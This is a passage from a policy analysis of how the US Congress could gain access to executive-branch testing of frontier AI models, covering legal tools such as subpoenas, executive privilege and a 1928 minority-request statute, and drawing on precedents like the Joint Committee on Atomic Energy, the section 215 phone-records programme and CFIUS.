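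It is disputed whether members automatically have a "need to know", the job-related reason that a reader must also have. Members can argue that their constitutional duties give them one, while the executive claims the final decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's control over access to national security information to his role as commander in chief. However, that case concerned a civilian employee's clearance, and the Court left open the possibility that Congress could set different rules. Executive Order 13526 contains no instructions about disclosure to Congress, and no other law restricts it. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal ground for withholding information from Congress.

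In practice, agencies give some requesters in Congress priority over others. The Federation of American Scientists described Air Force rules from 2012 that favoured the armed services committees over others, and the leaders of those committees over their other members. Members of the defence committees had access to most of the Pentagon's especially restricted programmes, but officials briefed only a select group on the most sensitive ones. If a member asked for information for his or her own legislative work, without a committee's backing, the Air Force treated that member like any other requester.

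Staff do need clearances, which is a serious obstacle for AI oversight because few legislators could interpret a benchmark score without expert help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each member may normally have only two cleared personal staff, though senators on certain committees get a third. Personal staff in the House cannot get access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers much material on intelligence sources and methods. Committee staff can get access if the committee's chair requests it.

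Executive agencies, most often the Pentagon, investigate congressional staff and grant their clearances, as ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) explains. This gives the agencies under scrutiny a say in who may examine them. Congress also imposes some of the limits itself, and a memo by a former House subcommittee chief of staff, published by the nonproliferation policy group NPEC, argues that it has restricted its own oversight by doing so. Either chamber could raise its cap on cleared staff without the President's agreement.

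### Secrecy laws that do not apply to Congress

A congressional committee could ask for the 60 pages that officials refused to give Protect Democracy in October. It would not have to argue about exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act, because the Act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. 552(d)).

It is less clear whether the clause helps a member who asks alone. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to treat committee chairs as the only members who officially speak for Congress. But the Justice Department has long maintained that an individual member has only the rights of an ordinary requester.

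Company secrets are not much of an obstacle for a committee either. Officials often cite the Trade Secrets Act, but federal courts have held that agencies and companies cannot use a law against public disclosure to keep documents from Congress, since giving a document to a committee does not make it public. An agency that still fears liability can ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives it legal cover to hand the document over. The courts' reasoning should also apply to the 2015 cybersecurity statute that officials cited in October, and to the nondisclosure terms between the government and developers, because Congress is not a party to those terms.

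Congress can restrict its own access to information by statute but rarely does. It has done so for tax returns, which only the tax committees may routinely obtain. Any other committee needs a resolution from its chamber. No comparable law covers AI test results.

### Executive privilege

A president can still invoke executive privilege, which covers several privileges of different strengths. Courts give "the utmost deference" to claims that protect military and diplomatic secrets. The privilege for confidential communications between a president and his advisers is weaker, and a committee can overcome it by showing that the material is "demonstrably critical" to its work. The privilege for agencies' internal deliberations, like the matching exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, does not cover final decisions, so it is a weak basis for withholding the finished framework. It also does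 not apply when there is reason to suspect misconduct.

The draft executive order of 24 May is a much better candidate for privilege than the framework. Detailed results on a model's hacking ability might count as military secrets. However, a committee could reply that it can read them in a secure room without making them public, as open court would.

Two cases suggest how a court would weigh such a dispute. In 1974 the appeals court in Washington refused to give the Senate Watergate committee President Nixon's tapes, partly because the House already had many of them and Nixon had published transcripts. The court thought legislators seldom need the most precise evidence to decide what the law should be. In 2021 the same court let a House committee have Donald Trump's records for its investigation of the January 6 attack, after President Biden had declined to assert privilege. A committee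 investigating AI tests would therefore have to explain why a summary isn't enough. Its best answer would be that it needs the actual scores to find out whether officials treated similar models alike.

### Subpoenas and the calendar

Committees get most of their information by asking for it, and disputes usually end in a compromise. When negotiation fails, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Most House chairs can do so alone, after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do so without the senior minority member's consent. Other Senate chairs usually need either that consent or a committee vote, which the majority can win. The November election matters so much because minority members mostly have to rely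 on requests.

An official who wilfully defies a subpoena commits a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It is unlikely to prosecute someone who refused on the sitting President's orders. Each chamber of Congress can also arrest people who defy it, but neither seems to have done so since the 1930s.

Congress's remaining option is to enforce a subpoena in court, which can take years. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. Judges spent most of the next two years considering whether the House could sue at all. McGahn gave a closed-door interview in June 2021, under a settlement reached after Trump had left office. If Democrats issued a subpoena for the AI framework in February 2027 and it took as long, they would get an answer in about March 2029, two months after the administration ends. A statute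 lets the Senate bring such lawsuits, but not against executive officials who refuse on grounds of governmental privilege.

Congress can act faster by withholding money or refusing to confirm nominees, but it would have to choose its target carefully. Cutting the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre would hurt an agency that has published its work, while White House offices and the NSA hold many of the missing records.

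A committee can also subpoena the AI companies, which received the framework and the messages about trusted partners. The executive branch has tried to block such a subpoena before. In the 1970s a House commerce subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's letters requesting wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying, citing national security. In 1976 the appeals court told the two branches to negotiate. When they failed to agree, the court held that neither had absolute authority over the records and set up a procedure for the subcommittee to check a sample. A court might do the same with AI test results that a developer holds.

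### What a minority can request

A 1928 statute, 5 U.S.C. 2954, gives minority members a stronger way to get information than writing a letter. Any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can request information on a matter within their committee's jurisdiction, and the agency "shall" provide it. Both committees oversee government operations generally, so a request about AI testing would probably qualify.

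It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a request. In 2017 eight Democrats asked the General Services Administration for records on the Old Post Office Building in Washington, which had become a Trump hotel. The agency refused, members sued, and a district court dismissed the case. The D.C. Circuit (2020) reversed the dismissal in *Maloney v. Murphy*. It held that people who are denied information a statute entitles them to suffer a personal injury, which gives them standing, a sufficient personal stake to bring a case. Two years later the full court declined to rehear the case. In the D.C. Circuit (2022) order, Judge Patricia Millett stressed that the court had decided only the question of standing and not, for example, whether the 1928 law gives members any right to sue.

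The Justice Department's *Carnahan v. Maloney* (2022) then asked the Supreme Court to rule on standing. The Court agreed to hear the case in May 2023, but the Democrats dropped it in June. They had won control of the House in the meantime and obtained most of the documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *Senate Democrats Invoke Rare Rule to Demand Epstein Files From DOJ* (2025). The Court vacated the appeals court's decision, so it is no longer binding. Justia's *Carnahan v. Maloney* (2023) records that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented from the decision to vacate.

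A new lawsuit might also fail on standing. Mank (2022), in *Seven Members of Congress*, points to *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required people who are denied information to prove that the denial had harmful effects. The members who sued over the hotel might not have been able to prove this.

In the latest attempt to use the statute, in July 2025, eight Democratic senators requested the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A follow-up letter complained that they had received none of the documents (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego, Homeland Security Democrats Demand DOJ Compliance on Release of Epstein Files*). Congress later passed a law ordering the department to release the files by 19 December. Months after the deadline, the Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, accused the department of still hiding some of them and asked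 the Republican majority to let the Senate sue (Senate Democrats, *As Trump Justice Department Continues to Illegally Hide Full Epstein Files*). A law requiring the release of AI findings could run into the same problem if the majority did not want to enforce it.

From January, the 1928 statute will mainly help Republicans, who could use it to request AI records that a Democratic chair chose not to seek.

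### Whether the NSA's benchmarking is an intelligence activity

The National Security Act requires the President to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The heads of the agencies involved have a similar duty, though they must act with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. If benchmarking commercial AI models is an intelligence activity, the NSA must tell these committees about it without waiting for a request. The Act does not settle whether it is one, because it lists covert actions and financial intelligence as included in the term but gives no full definition.

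There are good reasons to think benchmarking counts as intelligence work. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises that the director of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, decides which models are covered. Developers can decline to give early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Studying a company's product without needing its consent is closer to intelligence work than to a testing service. The results would also show the NSA which models are most useful for breaking into foreign networks.

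On the other side, product testing doesn't become intelligence work merely because the NSA takes part. Using a benchmark to warn of new hacking tools also fits the NSA's job of protecting sensitive government networks. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee defines intelligence activities largely in terms of information about foreign countries, along with counterintelligence, covert action and work that supports these, while a test of an American model produces information about American software. The executive order also makes the Treasury and CISA jointly responsible for the process.

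Whether the duty to inform applies probably depends on how the NSA uses the test results. If it uses them only to decide whether a model is covered, the work is closer to product evaluation. If it also uses them to choose tools against foreign targets, the tests support intelligence collection and the duty should apply. Since one score can serve both purposes, the intelligence committees have a good claim to all the scores. Courts rarely hear such disputes, so what the committees see will probably depend on what they insist on.

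Full access for the intelligence committees would help them but could hurt other committees. The Act takes no powers away from the commerce, science or homeland security committees, but officials may treat the intelligence committees as the only proper audience. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales took this view of classified intelligence at a 2006 hearing, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and would not answer many of the House Judiciary Committee's questions about surveillance. The committee's Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, complained that it had been "put in the trash heap".

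The other committees would then have to ask the intelligence committees for the results. In the House, the intelligence committee's chair decides after consulting the senior minority member, and can offer full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing. The committee may also limit access at the executive's request. Its membership makes it a poor substitute for the other committees. House rules reserve seats on it for members of the appropriations, defence, foreign affairs and judiciary committees, as they did in 1995–96, but none for members of the commerce or science committees.

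If the answer is no, the Act does not require the NSA to tell any committee about its benchmarking. The commerce, science and homeland security committees could seek the information themselves, but they would have to know what to ask for. The armed services committees might then be the best way for the rest of the House to get access. The House Armed Services Committee's rules let any representative with a need to know review the classified material it holds, which is less restrictive than the intelligence committee's approach.

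The worst outcome for Congress would be for officials to tell the intelligence committees that benchmarking is commercial product testing and tell the commerce committees that it is intelligence. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that names the committees and the records they must receive.

### Four scales of access

"Full congressional access" could mean different things depending on who receives the information, what it contains, when it arrives and what the recipients may do with it. For each of these, the table lists the possible levels and the minimum for full access, which here means that the executive doesn't choose what Congress sees.

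| Scale | Steps, from least to most | Minimum for full access |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees | The Gang of Eight; the responsible committees; all members. Cleared staff may or may not join them | The responsible committees and their cleared staff |
| What they see | That a review exists; its outcome; the findings; the methods | The rules, and the outcome, reasons and findings of every review, with methods on request |
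| When they see it | After a decision; before it | Soon after every decision |
| What they may do next | Ask; publish; block | Ask for any underlying record, and publish through the chamber's own procedures |

The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of both parties on the intelligence committees. The law lets the President limit notice to this group only for covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad, and testing an AI model isn't one. By custom, the executive sometimes tells only the four intelligence committee leaders, known as the "Four Corners", about other sensitive activities. Briefings for such small groups usually exclude staff, so the legislators would have to judge a hacking benchmark on their own. A whole committee with two or three cleared computer scientists would be much better able to judge it. Extending access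 to all 535 voting members would add more risk of leaks than expertise, though there is little reason to withhold the general rules and annual totals from any of them.

The scale of content starts with whether a review exists, because a committee cannot ask about a model if it doesn't know that officials tested it. A complete list of reviews would be valuable even without scores, since the committee could choose which ones to examine. If officials made the choice, they could leave out embarrassing reviews. Outcomes and findings would let the committee compare how the government treated different companies. It would need the methods less often, mainly when it suspected a test was faulty.

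Telling Congress before a decision would let members object in time, but it would also let them lobby for a company in their state. Sometimes there would be no time for advance notice, as with the June directive to Anthropic. Notice within a few days after that decision would have let a committee ask for the evidence while the models were still off the market.

Congress would need more than access to block a decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber overrule an executive decision. The congressional override that the Center for American Progress has suggested would therefore have to pass both chambers and go to the President, who could veto it. Congress can also refuse to fund a programme, but that is a clumsy way to reverse a decision about one model.

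### How Congress can publish what it learns

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning members of Congress "in any other Place" about what they say in either chamber, so the government could not prosecute a senator for reading a classified finding aloud on the Senate floor. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication of the papers. The Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that press releases also fall outside the clause. A member who sent a finding to a reporter would therefore take a much greater legal risk than one who read it into the record.

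The clause does not protect members from their own chamber, which can censure or expel them. The ethics committees can investigate leaks of intelligence. An agency could also respond to a disclosure by sharing less with everyone, so members have reason to treat disclosure as a last resort.

Both chambers have a formal alternative. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400 and clause 11(g) of House Rule X let the intelligence committees release classified information in four steps:

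1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive wants the information to stay secret, the committee notifies the President.
3. The President has five days to object in writing and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
4. If he objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full chamber, which considers it in closed session and votes.

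In 2018, with President Trump's approval, the House committee used this procedure to release a memo criticising FBI surveillance. Neither chamber is known to have used it to publish something over a president's objection. The procedure still gives the committees some leverage, because a president who objects must do so personally and give reasons.

Only the intelligence committees can use this route. If the science committee obtained a classified finding about a model, it would have to persuade the executive to declassify it, or persuade the intelligence committee or the full House to act. Calling benchmarking an intelligence activity would therefore exclude some committees but give Congress its clearest path to publication.

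Committees can publish company secrets more easily. In the House, a majority vote is enough to release confidential material received in a closed session, and the Speech or Debate Clause protects members who reveal a trade secret at a hearing. Developers might share less with the government if they thought disclosure was likely. Committees can reassure them by accepting redactions or reading the records at a secure government site.

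A committee can also publish its conclusions without publishing the evidence. For example, it could announce that it had compared every score with every decision and found that officials held two companies to different standards. That statement would not reveal the threshold or any model's score. Officials might still claim that the statement was classified, and the committee would then have to accept that or use the procedures above.

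## How Congress has overseen other secret programmes

Since 1946 Congress has tried several ways of overseeing programmes that it could not debate in public. It came closest to full access with nuclear weapons and power. Only a handful of members at first knew about the executive's surveillance after 2001. The public record probably makes secret oversight look worse than it is, because leaks and inquiries expose the failures, while a committee that quietly persuades an agency to fix something may leave no public record of it for decades.

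### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of nuclear technology. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a history of the committee, cites an earlier study's view that the AEC might have ignored this duty if a resolution had imposed it instead of a statute. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to answer the committee's requests about atomic energy. A committee on AI testing would need a similarly broad right to information, since the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the Commerce Department may each hold part of the record.

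The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could also act on what it learned. Both chambers sent it all their bills on atomic energy, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to report legislation. It had about 20 staff on average, while a 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit some decisions to the committee and wait before carrying them out. For example, it had to wait 30 days before exchanging restricted data with another country. The Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling would now prevent a committee from vetoing such a decision, but a waiting period would still be lawful because it only gives Congress time to pass a bill.

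The committee's best-documented success concerned American nuclear weapons in Europe. In late 1960 some of its members inspected more than 15 weapons installations in eight countries. The law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. But at a closed meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that the group had found only "token custody" and that allied forces had practical control. He worried about spies, saboteurs and a colonels' revolt in an unstable country.

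Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. The weapons laboratories developed one, and by September 1962 the government was seeking $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks, now called permissive action links. A researcher at the RAND Corporation had recommended locks for nuclear weapons in 1958, so the idea was not the committee's alone. But General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the 1962 meeting that the committee's recommendations on Europe had been very helpful. He had reason to be polite to legislators with power over his programmes, but the request for money suggests that their advice had mattered.

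In a letter to the President about the inspection, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained that consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories had helped to prepare and review its report word for word. This expert help allowed the members to propose a technical remedy as well as identify a problem. They also knew enough to object when officials wanted to put the locks on weapons already entirely in American hands, where Holifield thought the locks might only cause delay.

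Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had handled the matter in complete secrecy, but its meetings did not always stay secret. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* describes a closed session on weapons custody on 2 February 1960 that was followed the next morning by a well-informed story in a New York newspaper. Executive branch officials had also attended, so the leak may not have come from Congress.

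AEC officials who withheld information from the committee could damage their careers. Lewis Strauss, who became the agency's chairman in 1953, kept some information from the committee because he thought sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the following year the Senate rejected his nomination as Commerce Secretary by 49 votes to 46. The committee confirmed his successor at the AEC only after he assured members that he shared their views on how to run the agency.

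Members of Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew far less than those on it. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He became a member of the joint committee in 1971, after the military refused to tell his foreign relations subcommittee where it had placed weapons overseas. Other members of Congress usually deferred to the joint committee, according to *Containing the Atom*, Walker's (1992) history of nuclear regulation. They seldom had a competing bill to consider or the information to write one.

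This arrangement gave great influence to a group that wanted nuclear power to expand. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating the nuclear industry, and the committee pressed it to promote the industry faster. Symington was shocked by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had over the committee. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

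One episode supports that charge. In 1964 and 1965 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated a study of the worst accident that a power reactor could have. They calculated that an accident at one of the larger reactors then planned could kill up to 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in the 1957 version. The AEC told the committee in general terms that the damage could be substantially greater than the earlier study had found. Neither published the figures, and Congress renewed the industry's accident insurance scheme in 1965. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. The researchers had assumed an extremely unlikely accident, so the AEC had reason to fear that the figures would mislead people. But the committee's members shared that fear, so their right to information did not help the public.

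Congress abolished the joint committee in August 1977 but preserved the committee's right to information. In the US Code, *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) requires the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction "fully and currently informed". Access is now spread among committees with different interests.

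AI testing, like early nuclear work, is technical, important to national security and hard for most members of Congress to judge. The agencies that test AI models for danger also want to use them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted reactors. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material, while private companies own the leading AI models and know more about them than any agency does. An AI committee with the same rights as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would learn only what developers had told the government, unless it also subpoenaed the companies.

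In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. When Congress adopted that system of secrecy, it also gave one of its own committees a right of access to the information it kept secret.

### The intelligence committees and the Gang of Eight

For almost 30 years after establishing the CIA in 1947, Congress left intelligence oversight largely to a few senior members, some of whom preferred not to know the details. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found, for example, that the NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three American companies over three decades. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

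The rules creating the House and Senate intelligence committees repeated the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's right to be kept "fully and currently informed". In 2004, the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested the old joint committee as a possible model. Soon afterwards, the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the intelligence committees were using this right properly, or whether it no longer had the same force.

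Early briefings could leave members of Congress uninformed about covert operations. In 1984 the CIA helped to mine harbours in Nicaragua. Its director, William Casey, mentioned the mines to the Senate committee in one sentence of a briefing that lasted more than two hours. The committee's Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, protested that he had not known, and Casey then agreed to more detailed notification procedures. But in January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and ordered Casey not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

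Oversight worked worst when the executive branch informed only a few members of Congress. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' international communications without warrants. The White House briefed the intelligence committees' leaders and at times the rest of the Gang of Eight. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could neither evaluate nor endorse the programme, because he was not a technician or a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter to prove that he had objected. The *New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in December 2005.

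Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, later told inspectors general that no member of Congress had suggested in the briefings that the agency stop the programme. Defenders of such briefings can reasonably say that informed leaders of both parties let it continue, but Rockefeller's letter is a reason not to treat their silence as approval.

The intelligence committees oversaw secret programmes much better when their staff could read the records. The CIA began holding and harshly interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002, but the full committees learned of the programme only on 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush announced it. In 2009 the Senate committee began its own study, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. The study concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about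 the interrogations. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed important parts of it.

Even this access depended on the executive. The committee's staff worked on computers that the CIA supplied, and the agency's inspector general confirmed in 2014 that CIA employees had improperly searched part of the system. The White House withheld about 9,400 documents that might be subject to executive privilege. The study came years too late to affect the interrogations. It shows that legislators can reconstruct a secret programme in detail, but they may need five years, during which several generations of AI models would be released and replaced.

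Auditors could do some of this work more regularly. The Congressional Research Service (2007) lists long-standing proposals to clarify and expand the Government Accountability Office's authority over the intelligence agencies, particularly the CIA. For AI testing, auditors with access to the NSA's records could compare scores with decisions, and members of Congress could concentrate on the cases that looked wrong.

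### Phone records and the secret reading of section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government ask a secret court for orders to obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From May 2006, officials used it to collect records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States, including the numbers and the length of each call but not what people said. They argued that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA needed it to find the few calls that mattered. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, reported that the government's first application relied heavily on a 2004 ruling by the same court about internet records.

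Congress had to renew section 215 periodically, so officials tried to inform it. According to the government's own account, quoted in emptywheel's *Administration's Own White Paper Backs Claim Mike Rogers Did Not Share Dragnet* (2013), the Justice Department gave the intelligence committees a classified briefing paper in December 2009 that they could show to every member of Congress. Both committees did so before Congress voted on renewal in February 2010. Members had to read the paper in a secure room. It disclosed the essential fact that the court's orders covered substantially all the calls the companies handled.

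In February 2011 the committees received an updated paper before the next renewal, according to emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Invitation to Dance* (2013). This time the House committee did not pass it on. International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* reported that representatives first elected in 2010 had therefore never seen a briefing paper on the programme, though many of them voted on renewal. The committee, then chaired by the Republican Mike Rogers, held briefings for members instead of letting them read the document, according to International Business Times' *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*.

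A briefing was a poor substitute for the paper because members had to know what to ask. Justin Amash, a Republican representative from Michigan, later compared these briefings to a guessing game. The executive had given the paper to the intelligence committees to share with all members, so the failure to share it occurred within Congress. A law on AI testing that required officials to inform only one committee could fail in the same way.

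Two Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, knew about the programme and thought the public would object. During the renewal debate in May 2011, Wyden warned that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not reveal the interpretation, even on the Senate floor, without risking punishment by the Senate. The Senate voted 72 to 23 for renewal.

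In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it publicly without revealing classified information. In June the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists a court order for the records of the telephone company Verizon, and the programme became public.

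Open review soon produced objections that secret oversight had not. According to Free Government Information, a website about public documents, 13 senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for an unclassified report so that Congress and the public could debate the surveillance. In January 2014 the board recommended ending the programme. Its majority concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board later noted that two of its five members did not want to end the collection before the government had an adequate alternative.

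The government also argued in court that Congress had ratified the programme. Courts often presume that legislators who renew a law without changing it accept how judges have interpreted it. In December 2013 William Pauley, a federal district judge in New York, agreed with the government, noting that it had made briefing papers available. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* in May 2015. It held that Congress could not have ratified a secret interpretation that many members and the public did not know about, and that the statute did not authorise the collection. Congress ended the bulk programme the following month and required the government to publish, or at least summarise, important rulings by the secret court.

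By the appeals court's reasoning, if the government relies on an undisclosed reading of a statute to review AI models under the voluntary framework, showing that reading to a few legislators would not be good evidence that Congress had approved it. The comparison is limited because Congress already knows that the testing exists, whereas most of the public did not know that the NSA was collecting their phone records. Members can therefore ask sensible questions about AI testing without waiting for a leak.

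### Foreign investment reviews and company secrets

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of executive agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. Companies give CFIUS details about their owners, products and plans. The law exempts these filings from public records requests but lets CFIUS share the information with Congress and its committees, which must keep it confidential.

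Congress gained more access to the reviews of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) after a political crisis in 2006. That January, CFIUS cleared DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to take over terminals at several American ports. At the time, CFIUS had to report to Congress only when the President personally decided a case, which was rare because companies usually withdrew a risky deal before it reached him. Most members learned of the DP World deal from the press. The House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block it, and DP World agreed to sell the American operations.

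A 2007 law closed much of this gap. It requires CFIUS to notify Congress after finishing each case and senior officials to certify that no national security concerns remain unresolved. Party leaders and the heads of the responsible committees can request a briefing on any completed case, and their cleared staff may attend. If a case involves critical infrastructure, the legislators who represent the American company's home state and district have the same right.

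CFIUS has to give these briefings only after it makes a decision, when a mistake may be hard to reverse. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often members of Congress request briefings or catch mistakes, because the notices and briefings are also confidential. The public gets an annual report with statistics, which for 2023 included 233 full notices and 109 shorter declarations.

Of these cases, CFIUS is the closest to AI testing in how it handles company secrets. Most filings are voluntary, but if a company does not file, CFIUS may investigate anyway and the President may undo the purchase. Hundreds of companies a year share sensitive information with CFIUS under a law that lets Congress see it. This is evidence against the claim that developers would refuse to share information if Congress had access. The evidence is not conclusive, because CFIUS can give companies legal certainty about their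 deals, and the voluntary framework offers AI developers nothing comparable.

The 2006 crisis also shows why it matters which event triggers a report. If Congress required a report only when the NSA's director formally designated a covered frontier model, officials and a developer could informally agree to delay a model's release without anyone having to tell Congress. A duty to report every completed or abandoned review would be harder to avoid.

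### The laboratory directors' letters

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. In 1995 President Clinton began requiring the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, to assess every year whether the weapons still worked. Congress put the practice into law in 2002. Each director must report on the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons the laboratory is responsible for, and on whether an explosive test is needed to resolve a problem. The commander of the country's nuclear forces makes a separate assessment.

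The law, now 50 U.S.C. 2525, requires the directors to submit the letters by 1 December. By 1 February the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass them to the President "without change", though they can attach comments. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. Congress later added a requirement that, if the President misses this deadline, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March.

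This system lets political leaders disagree with a technical finding but not rewrite it. The letters are classified, so the public cannot check how often directors have raised problems the administration would have preferred to leave out. Officials have regularly said the assessments show no need to resume explosive testing. The directors are not fully independent, since they depend on the Energy Department for money and often assess weapons their own laboratories designed. The law tries to correct for this by requiring teams of experts to challenge each laboratory's conclusions.

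The same rule would suit findings about AI models, because critics fear political appointees could alter them. If the heads of testing at the Commerce Department's centre and the NSA had to send Congress their findings unaltered, an appointee who disagreed would have to say so in a separate comment. An annual letter can work for nuclear weapons, which change gradually, but it would be too slow for a frontier model, which may be on the market for months before the next letter is due. Congress could instead require a letter soon after each review.

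### Reports on undisclosed software flaws

In December 2019, Congress required reports on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it had not created. The process governs how agencies handle software flaws, and its charter is public. Each year, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the intelligence committees how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they disclosed to the companies responsible. An unclassified section must give the total number disclosed and the number known to have been fixed.

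The government released its first public figure in early 2025, reporting that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. This figure is of little use for judging the quality of the decisions, because the government did not publish the number of flaws it kept secret. The intelligence committees can at least compare the numbers submitted and disclosed. They must also be told how many flaws bypassed the process under an exception in the charter, which covers cases such as agreements with foreign partners. Without that number, the committees could miss an agency that followed the published rules strictly but used the exception for its hardest cases.

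This case is the closest of these to AI testing in subject, because both the flaws and the models can help the NSA attack foreign networks and help criminals attack American ones. It combines public rules, classified decisions and regular figures for Congress. But Congress could not tell from totals whether officials had treated two AI developers alike.

### Why some arrangements worked better

The table compares the cases on three points that seem to have affected the results. It covers the surveillance briefings after 2001 and the Senate's interrogation study separately because the same committees had very different access in each.

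| Case | What prompted officials to share | Who could examine the details | How Congress could use what it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | A standing duty in statute | Members, a large staff and laboratory consultants | Write laws, delay decisions, refuse nominees |
| Surveillance briefings after 2001 | The White House's choice | A few leaders without staff | Object privately |
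| Senate interrogation study | The committee's demand | Committee staff with millions of pages | Publish a summary after declassification |
| Phone records | The approach of a renewal vote | Members who read the paper; in 2011 the House committee withheld it | Refuse renewal, but not explain why in public |
| CFIUS | The end of each case | Specified leaders and their cleared staff | Question a completed decision, change the law |
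| Laboratory letters | A yearly deadline | The defence committees | Fund repairs, question the secretaries |
| Software flaws | A yearly deadline | The intelligence committees, mostly as totals | Ask about trends and exceptions |

Congress was better informed when officials had to report at a fixed point, such as the end of a case, than when they decided what was important enough to mention. Casey could say that he had told the Senate about the mines in Nicaragua's harbours, and the White House could say that it had briefed Congress on warrantless surveillance, but neither could have said that they had handed over a complete list.

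Expert staff made the biggest difference to what members could do with the information they received. Agnew's advice helped the atomic energy committee move from a general worry about weapons custody to a specific device that addressed it, and Senate staff reconstructed the CIA's interrogations from the agency's own records. Without expert staff to consult, Rockefeller could not evaluate the information he was given, which was some of the most sensitive in the government.

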